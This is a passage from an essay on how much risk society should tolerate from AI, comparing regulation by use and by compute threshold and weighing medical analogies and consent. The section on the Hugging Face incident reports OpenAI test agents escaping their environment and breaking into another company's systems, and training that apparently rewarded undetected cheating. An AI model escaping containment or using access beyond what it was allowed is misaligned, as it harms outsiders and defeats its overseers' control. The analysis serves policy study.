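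These defences also take time to build, and attackers may strike before they are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI's effect on jobs but not about its dangers. Slow adoption protects jobs, but attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

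Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen the targets of attacks before restricting models, because rivals can match a frontier model within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that makes nuclear weapons hard to build. When internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, the response was better software and rewards for people who reported flaws, not limits on who could use a computer. The American government tried to restrict encryption, fearing it would help criminals, but later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the years of worms were painful and that attackers had the advantage for a while. Society could learn from those attacks because it recovered from them, so the precedent is less reassuring about an attack that kills large numbers of people.

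Regulation by use can also miss a failure that many uses share. Suppose 500 companies build products on one model, and each product's regulator accepts a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each year. The expected number of failures is 0.05 a year, whether or not they share a cause. If the products fail independently, two or more will fail in the same year about once every 800 years. If every failure comes from the same flaw in the model, all 500 will fail together about once every 10,000 years. Every product meets its regulator's limit in both cases, but no regulator has set a limit on the chance that all 500 fail together.

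Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that relying on one model is dangerous, and mention the worms that exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They take this as a reason to have more companies build models. Competition would help if the models had different flaws, which is less likely if developers all train them in similar ways.

### Chemicals and computing power

Chemicals are about as general-purpose as electricity. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The European Union has no single risk tolerance for chlorine, but its Seveso directive regulates sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance.

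A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has to notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it also needs a safety report and emergency plans. A swimming pool with a few drums of chlorine has too little to be covered. A site with several toxic substances divides the quantity of each by its threshold and adds the results, and the rules apply if the total is at least one. For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene, which has a threshold of 0.3 tonnes, give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is covered even though it is below both thresholds.

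The EU's AI Act treats models in a similar way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Legislators wrote these duties without listing everything people might do with a model, which weakens the claim that a general technology can be regulated only by its uses. But while both laws use a quantity, of chlorine or of computing, to determine who has to assess the danger, neither settles how much risk to accept.

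The parallel fails because a unit of computing, unlike a tonne of chlorine, has no known hazard. Chemists know how poisonous chlorine is, and a site that holds 10 tonnes can't release more than that, so the quantity puts an upper bound on the worst accident. Koessler and colleagues call training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. It predicts roughly what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to how much harm will follow.

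The relationship also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable, whereas a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1976. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A toxicologist could help to settle a tenfold disagreement about chlorine, but nobody has the equivalent knowledge about computing.

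Koessler and colleagues would therefore use computing thresholds only to pick out models that need closer study, not to decide whether a release goes ahead. The AI Act also leaves some room for judgement. The European Commission can classify a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

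In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped software with unauthorised changes.

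OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* shows that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI then got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI only then connected the two events.

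The incident challenges the claim that harm arises only in use, because nobody had put these agents to use. OpenAI says that the main model was an internal prototype not meant for release, and that the test lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. Willison (2026) suspects from OpenAI's account that the model was still in training. If so, the harm occurred before OpenAI had a finished model to evaluate.

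An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two self-described long-standing supporters of technological progress, describes the incident as a badly run test. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured environment and turned off its standard safeguards. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to learn when it will fail. It adds that every high-profile incident of this kind has happened in a test, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

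Much of this reading is right. A test with the safeguards turned off is weak evidence of how often a product with safeguards will do harm. Ordinary defences also worked to some extent, since Hugging Face noticed the attack and revoked the credentials before OpenAI knew what had happened. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly cite that as an example of the resilience they recommend.

But the comparison with a prototype flight also supports stricter rules for tests. American regulations allow flight tests only over open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic, so that a crash is unlikely to kill anyone on the ground. Hugging Face was much like the people on the ground, because it hadn't agreed to take part in the test. Afterwards its chief executive had to ask OpenAI for records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging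 Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). A regulator of aircraft, hospitals or banks would have had no reason to examine the test beforehand.

The agents also bypassed the gradual process by which, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI systems earn access to important things. Nobody at Hugging Face had decided to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider that an agent might escape and copy itself, but they treat this as a kind of misalignment, the risk they call the most speculative. The July incident shows that an agent can get out and harm outsiders before anyone deploys it, though it doesn't show that an escaped agent could cause a global catastrophe.

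A defender of regulation by use could count testing as another use and set a separate risk tolerance for it. That would be consistent, but the regulator would then have to inspect developers and set limits before release, much as people who compare AI to a hazardous installation already recommend.

### How much of the risk comes with the model

The choice between the two approaches depends on how much of the risk comes from the model itself and how much comes from the way people use it. If nearly all of it comes from use, the regulators of aviation, hospitals and banks can deal with it, and a limit on the model would add costs but little safety. If much of it comes from the model, every product built on that model carries a danger that none of those regulators can control alone.

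The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to divide the risk between a model and the system around it. Dubach stresses that the incident involved an agent system, not only a model, because the outcome also depended on the system's tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring. A chatbot from 2022 would almost certainly have stayed inside the same poorly secured environment, and the same agents might have stayed inside a better-secured one. The Breakthrough essay partly blames the model as well, saying that training had rewarded undetected cheating and so taught the agents to cheat.

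The risk that agents escape during a test can't be divided into fixed shares for their training and the barrier. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that agents will try to break out during a test, and a one in 100 chance that the barrier will fail if they do. The chance of an escape is then one in 1,000 per test. Better training that halves the first probability halves the risk, and so does a better barrier that halves the second. The two probabilities are also connected, because a more capable model is more likely to get through the same barrier.

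Researchers could still measure whether the rate of serious failures depends more on the model or on the setting. They could run different models in one setting, then one model in many settings, and compare how much the rate varies. If it varied mainly with the setting, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If more capable models made serious failures more common in nearly every setting, that would support a limit on the model. The answer may differ between kinds of harm. A hospital can check a bad diagnosis before acting on it, but Hugging Face had only its own security staff to protect it from OpenAI's agents.

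When a developer publishes a model's parameters, a larger share of the risk is attributable to the model itself, because the developer can no longer monitor for abuse or cut off a user. The developer's last chance to limit the danger is the decision to publish, which it has to make without knowing how the model will be used.

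## The comparison with surgery, medicines and public health

Doctors take risks that no regulator of reactors or aircraft would allow. Coronary bypass surgery kills roughly one patient in fifty, but surgeons still offer it because many patients would die sooner without it. People who compare AI with medicine apply this reasoning to the whole world, arguing that society should set its tolerance for AI risk by comparing the danger of building AI with the danger of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure, so deciding not to build it could also lead to deaths, whereas nobody would have died if Brookhaven had never switched on its collider.

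### Bostrom's surgery argument

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case for this view. He is a philosopher best known for his warnings about human extinction. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which several critics of AI development, including Stuart Russell, have used. Bostrom's example is a patient with severe heart disease who has perhaps several months to live. Without surgery, the patient's small daily risk of dying keeps adding up. An operation concentrates the risk in a single day and may add many healthy years.

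His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
3. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average.
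4. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73. This is probably too low, because people who reach 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood, but even 50 years would only lower the limit to 96%. The limit depends much more on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, and if it added one year, about 2%.

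### When to operate

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer make up for another year of deaths. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. For a risk that starts at 50%, it gives these results:

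| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The waits at both ends of the table are short, because waiting achieves little when research progresses slowly, and fast research is soon finished.

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. In the 10% row, discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the centuries people stand to gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Finally, people may value an extra decade more when they have 30 years left than when they have 1,300. A typical estimate of this effect from health economics raises the wait to a little over eight years.

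The model overstates how many lives a short delay would lose, however. It gives everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide, whereas the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right answer on his other assumptions is probably between the two, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. At the current death rate, a one-year delay that cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points saves more of the people alive today than it loses, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death that year.

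Bostrom thinks AI safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. He therefore advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes or turn into a permanent ban, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

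He also leaves out a great deal, most importantly the billions of people who might live later. All his figures count only people who already exist, an approach that philosophers call person-affecting.

### Jones on wealth and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; final version 2024) finds that the acceptable risk is far lower if AI makes people richer without making them live longer. His results depend on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income rises.

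In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, and this multiple rises as they get richer. Society should keep the AI running until the multiple reaches ten, when the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction equals the gain from 10% growth. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have run a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes 4.5 years and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on for either value of γ.

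Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction at the start, like the risk of an operation. The table shows the highest risk worth taking to get growth of 10% a year.

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 3, even infinite wealth would raise the limit only from 1.9% to 2.6%, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. The model does not limit the value of longer life in this way. Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. The case for accepting a risk of 25% or more therefore depends almost entirely on medical benefits, unless γ is close to 1.

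Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future people. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this gain comes from having more people alive at once, which not everyone would count as a reason to risk extinction.

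### Three medical standards

Medicine has no single risk tolerance that could be applied to AI. A patient can accept almost any risk for themselves, including an experimental operation that kills half the people who have it. The surgeon has to explain the dangers and the alternatives, and the patient can refuse even if the operation would probably save their life.

Drug regulators demand much more evidence. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it. Companies usually test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients and then on thousands, so that a dangerous drug harms as few people as possible. An AI company held to this standard would have to show the benefits of superintelligence before launching it, but it couldn't test it on a few dozen volunteers first if a failure would kill everyone. At most, the company could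 show that weaker systems had produced cures safely.

Even drug regulators make exceptions for dying people. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pressed the US Food and Drug Administration to release experimental drugs sooner because patients were dying while the trials ran. Since 2018, American law has let people with life-threatening illnesses try some drugs that have passed only the first stage of trials. These exceptions support Bostrom's point that delay can cause deaths, but they cover only patients who ask for the drug.

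Public health authorities impose risks on healthy people, though usually small ones. The smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million people who received it for the first time. American doctors gave it routinely until 1972, when smallpox had become so unlikely in the United States that the vaccine was the greater danger. In 1999, American officials stopped recommending a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, after it appeared to cause a bowel obstruction in about one infant in 10,000. Rotavirus killed few American children but hundreds of thousands a year in poorer countries, where the same vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused. A public health standard can therefore allow more risk where more people are dying. But an authority needs data from large numbers of people to justify a vaccine, and it can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

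| Standard | Who decides | What someone has to show | Tolerance it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting patient | The person at risk | The surgeon: that the patient understands the danger and the alternatives | Any level, but only for people who agree |
| Drug regulator | A government agency | The company: that trials found more benefit than harm | No fixed number, and no launch without evidence of benefit |
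| Public health | A health authority | The authority: that the measure prevents much more harm than it causes | Very low for each healthy person, but higher if the danger it prevents is greater |

Bostrom bases the high level of risk in his argument on surgery, but the decision about AI would apply to everyone, as in public health. Medicine doesn't normally accept such high risks for a whole population. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 20% risk of death if the patient consents, but no health authority would give a whole population a vaccine with a 20% chance of killing everyone.

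Public health also provides a precedent for spending heavily to avoid deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per head. Jones draws the same lesson in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), though he does not claim that the country spent the right amount. This is compatible with his model, because a society that would accept a large risk from AI if it could not reduce it could still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing it first.

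### Humanity as the patient

A surgeon who has calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

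Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close family members. The driver asks first, which AI companies haven't done. But AI's potential benefits, such as a cure for ageing, are worth far more than five minutes, so the example shows why companies should ask more clearly than it shows what people would answer.

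A defender of the surgery comparison can reply that doctors operate without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious and would die without treatment. But people can be asked about AI, and a conscious patient has the right to refuse. The defender can also reply that nobody agreed to die of old age, and that a majority vote to wait would impose death on sick people who would rather take the risk. This is harder to dismiss, because waiting does have victims. It shows that both choices impose something on people who object, but not that the companies developing AI should make the choice for them.

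It is uncertain what people would say if asked. Häggström expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He also argues that old people value staying alive, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study also found that the people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, which is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what risk humanity would accept.

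The surgery comparison also treats humanity as one patient with one condition, although Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young, healthy and comfortable people have more reason to wait. His heart patient has months to live, but the average person in his model has 40 years. A surgeon would probably advise a patient with 40 years left to wait if the treatment were getting safer every year.

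### When the operation fails

After a failed operation, the patient's family and everyone else live on, but human extinction would leave nobody. Bostrom's figures don't reflect this difference because he counts only people alive now. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse this approach all things considered and was examining one part of a more complex ethical view. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether humanity ends. The critic is right, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival would lower the acceptable risk.

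Jones acknowledges a similar limitation. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel they are different, and that this could justify lower limits.

Another reader in the discussion used the equivalence to build a counterexample. Suppose someone could extend the lives of 3% of people to 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the present 40, so this would be an improvement under Bostrom's simplest model. Nearly everyone would find it horrifying. The reader argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could have children.

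Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions. He also suggested that killing part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. Finally, he pointed out that choosing the survivors by lottery would give people equal chances but very unequal lives, and some people would object to that inequality in itself. The first reply is fair, but the reader answered that launching at a high risk can also be the best choice under the later models, such as the 32% in the second row of the table of waiting times. The second reply fits badly with the surgery comparison. A surgeon who operates does something to the patient, rather than just allowing medicine to progress, and medical ethics forbids killing one healthy person to save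 five others with their organs.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for speed while leaving himself room to say, if challenged, that he was only working out what follows from one ethical approach. The accusation is mostly unfair, because Bostrom refers to "existing people" in the paper's title and states this restriction in both the abstract and the conclusion. Häggström's fear of how policymakers might use the paper is more reasonable, since they could easily remember the comparison with surgery and forget that it leaves out future generations.

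### A treatment that nobody has tested

Surgeons know roughly how well bypasses work because they have performed millions of them. Nobody has cured ageing, and we don't know whether superintelligence could do it or whether everyone would receive the treatment. We can add this doubt to the simple model by assuming that people who survive the launch have only some chance of getting 1,400 years, and otherwise keep their 40. With a 10% chance of getting the cure, survivors would live 176 years on average and the acceptable risk would be 77%. The acceptable risk would fall to 25% with a 1% chance of the cure, and to 3% with a 0.1% chance.

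Someone can therefore strongly doubt the cure and still arrive at a risk limit far above what regulators allow for a reactor. Supporters of the surgery comparison can take this as a sign that their argument is robust, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because a large enough promised benefit can outweigh almost any doubt. Drug regulators refuse to reason this way. A company that claimed a one in 1,000 chance that its pill would let people live for 1,400 years would still have to run trials, and could not use the size of the promise to justify a 3% risk of killing every patient.

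A surgeon would also ask whether a safer treatment could do the same job. The limit of 97% assumes that without superintelligence, people's remaining life expectancy stays at 40 years. But ordinary medical research or narrower AI systems might also slow ageing, which would let people wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and suggests that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because most people alive today could still expect to be alive then. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability, which could change the best launch date by decades.

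## Whether exposure without consent calls for a stricter tolerance

Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, people can't opt out of the risk of a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of AI. Many people think regulators should allow much less risk when those exposed to it haven't chosen it. The best-known figure for how much less is a factor of 1,000, from "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", a 1969 article by the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. If the figure is right, someone who borrows a tolerance for AI from skiing or motorcycling has to divide it by 1,000 before applying it to bystanders.

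### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr wanted to find out how safe is safe enough without asking anyone. He assumed that society had already reached a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so that accident records would reveal what people accept. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences. It worked as follows:

1. For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure.
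2. He then estimated the yearly benefit per person in dollars. For electricity he used the national income that Americans would lose without it, about $1,000 each.
3. He plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones.
4. The voluntary curve lay about three orders of magnitude above the other, which gave him the factor of 1,000.

Both curves seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could carry eight times the risk.

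Starr did not present these results as rules. In 1970, as dean of engineering at UCLA, he wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg that he had only described past trade-offs and that the analysis was approximate and exploratory.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got quite different curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, not the cube as Starr had found. The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, airliners, electricity and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The other three points alone fit roughly a sixth-power curve.

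Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio describes the gap between them. If people accepted 1,000 times more voluntary risk at one level of benefit, the gap would close at about five times that benefit. Otway and Cohen conclude that any ratio drawn from these data is speculative. They don't offer the sixth power as a better law, since three points are too few to establish any curve.

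The benefit estimates are just as fragile. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry to estimate the benefit of electricity at no more than about $100 a person, a tenth of Starr's figure. Under the cube rule, a tenfold error in the benefit produces a thousandfold error in the accepted risk, as large as the whole gap Starr found.

Even with better data, the method couldn't use death rates from involuntary risks to show how much risk people would have agreed to. Someone who keeps skiing shows that they accept the risk of skiing, but someone who breathes the smoke from a power station may have no way to avoid it. Those rates might be low because of what regulators demanded, what engineers could achieve or what owners wanted. Starr himself observed that protecting an expensive plant can require more safety than the public demands.

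### What people say when asked

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues put the question directly to 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the method and repeat it with a more varied sample.

Each participant considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits and others rated the risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest relative to it. Everyone then judged whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or could be riskier, and by what factor. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave the risk people would accept. For example, a technology with a risk score of 60 that needed to be three times safer would have an accepted risk of 20. Participants also rated every activity on nine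 characteristics, including how voluntary, new, controllable and dreaded its risk was.

In 1978 people did accept somewhat more risk from activities they thought beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. Voluntariness mattered less than Starr's work suggested, as its correlation with perceived risk was only 0.08, compared with 0.64 for dread. Starr could still be right, because a person can think two activities equally dangerous but accept only the one they chose. Fischhoff and colleagues predicted accepted risk from perceived benefit and two factors that summarised the nine ratings. Voluntariness belonged almost entirely to the first factor, which mainly reflected how new and poorly understood a risk was. The second mainly reflected how severe its consequences were.

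Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that hazards people rate as voluntary also tend to be rated as controllable and well known. Someone who objects to an involuntary risk may therefore be objecting to its unfamiliarity. Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* made dread and unfamiliarity the standard explanation of why the public fears some technologies more than others. Dread had the stronger effect, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

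Dread partly reflects beliefs about the worst case. According to *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas an official study put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300. Four things predicted the risk ratings of students and League members almost perfectly: dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Adding voluntariness could hardly have improved the prediction.

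Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online, and this time voluntariness mattered. With the other characteristics held constant, each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale added about 10 points to an activity's perceived risk. But such estimates are unstable, because the nine characteristics overlap and there were only 30 activities. The link between benefit and accepted risk also disappeared. Some of the answers are hard to believe, since participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average but accepted handguns almost as they were.

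Their figures give a rough check on Starr. The ten activities rated most voluntary have an average accepted-risk score of 26, and the ten rated least voluntary have an average of 19, although people thought the second group was about twice as beneficial. This agrees with Starr that people accept more risk from voluntary activities, but the ratio is only 1.4. Nobody can convert these scores into death rates, so 1.4 is not an estimate of the true factor.

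The evidence therefore supports the direction of Starr's finding better than its size. People do seem to want more protection from risks they haven't chosen, but these studies can't fully separate the effect of consent from the effects of control, familiarity and dread. A regulator who wants a precedent would do better to start from the British limits, which allow workers ten times the risk allowed to the public. That factor reflects more than consent, because workers are also paid and trained, but officials did adopt it as a rule.

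### What justifies imposing a risk

Surveys and accident records can't settle whether it is wrong to expose people to a risk without their consent. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire. The stranger is unharmed and may never find out, but most of us would say the player wronged them. In her work on imposing risks in the 1980s, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also considered ordinary cases such as lighting a gas stove, which carries a tiny chance of an explosion that kills the neighbours. Nobody thinks a cook needs the neighbours' permission. A rule against every risk without consent would make ordinary life impossible, so a moral theory has to explain why lighting the stove is acceptable when playing Russian roulette with the stranger isn't.

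The difference in probability only partly explains why we accept the risk from a neighbour's stove but not from someone playing Russian roulette with a stranger. Pointing the revolver at a stranger for fun would still be objectionable if it had a million chambers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave a fuller explanation in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can give way if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Stoves can meet this condition because the neighbours have them too and everyone is better off in a society where people can cook, whereas nobody gains in this way from the roulette player.

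Hansson's test is stricter than weighing total harms against total benefits, because the justification has to hold for each person exposed. Even if an AI model will save more lives than it takes, the developer must be able to explain to a farmer who never uses AI why the risk is fair to him. The test sets a condition for imposing a risk but doesn't give a numerical limit.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a serious difficulty in "Bad Deaths" (1997), arguing that voluntariness is a matter of degree. When people call a risk involuntary, he wrote, they often mean that it is difficult or expensive to avoid, or that those exposed don't know about it. A resident of a smoggy city could move away, and a miner could find other work. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants also seem to have seen voluntariness as a matter of degree. They placed only nuclear power, pesticides and electric power on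 the involuntary side of the midpoint, and put motor vehicles and airliners, which made up half of Starr's involuntary curve, on the voluntary side.

Sunstein is right that the two categories are too crude, but his argument doesn't make consent irrelevant. It suggests that regulators should ask how hard it would be for someone to avoid a risk, and whether that person knows enough to try. The tolerance can then become stricter as the risk gets harder to avoid. This works better for AI than Starr's two curves, because some of the people exposed to AI's risks can avoid them far more easily than others.

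### Four groups exposed to AI

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a tax rule takes a risk much like the risk of using other consumer products. They can check the answer, use another source or stop using the chatbot. They consent only to dangers they know about, so a company that hides the chatbot's error rate can't rely on that consent. But if users understand that the chatbot makes mistakes, a fairly generous tolerance for those mistakes seems reasonable.

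Workers whose employers require them to use AI have less choice. A nurse whose hospital adopts a faulty warning system can refuse to rely on it only by risking her job. Economists sometimes treat higher pay as evidence that workers have agreed to a danger, as Starr did with miners' wages. But Otway and Cohen found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, and they cite pay references in which hazards account for at most 10% of industrial wages. A nurse who took her job before the hospital bought the system is even less likely to have been paid for the risk.

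Other people's use of AI can harm those who don't use it, such as the nurse's patients or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) is about military AI, which can endanger civilians as well as soldiers. These risks are hard or impossible to avoid, and the victims may not know that AI was involved. They are in much the same position as the neighbours of a chemical plant, so the tolerance for risks to them should start from the limits for the public.

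A global catastrophe would expose everyone. Living alone on a remote island might protect someone from an engineered pandemic, though hardly anyone could bear to live that way. It wouldn't protect them from an AI system that humanity had lost control of and that could kill everyone. The answer under Sunstein's test is clear for such a system, because no sacrifice would let a person avoid the risk. People don't consent to this risk by using a chatbot, since giving it up would leave the danger almost unchanged.

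The same model can therefore create both a voluntary risk and a completely involuntary one. When millions of people choose a company's product, their choice supports a tolerance only for the harms they could avoid by choosing differently. A regulator who followed this reasoning would set separate tolerances for different harms rather than one for the model.

Public fear is a poor substitute for this analysis. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it, and that we tolerate risks we're used to and fear new ones. Such fears can change. People rated nuclear power as exceptionally unfamiliar in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 activities on that factor. If regulators based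 the tolerance for AI risk on how strange AI feels, they would relax it as people got used to chatbots, even if the risk of catastrophe had grown.

### Whether a vote can stand in for consent

If nobody can ask eight billion people individually for their consent, a democratic decision might be the next best thing. Khlaaf and West argue that governments have failed to agree on tolerances for AI, which has let AI companies and AI safety organisations set them. They draw on Starr's later work, where he argued that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He thought that letting experts decide what is acceptable was a sign of autocracy.

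For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk of death, the level that British inspectors now treat as unacceptable, and a design target of one in 100 million. An expert can propose such figures without having the authority to impose them. Khlaaf and West regard existential risk from AI as speculative and think that talk of it has distorted the tolerances. Their case for democratic decisions doesn't depend on that view, and voters who take the risk of extinction seriously would have as much right to be heard as those who don't.

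The demand for public consent has also come from people who fear superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely.

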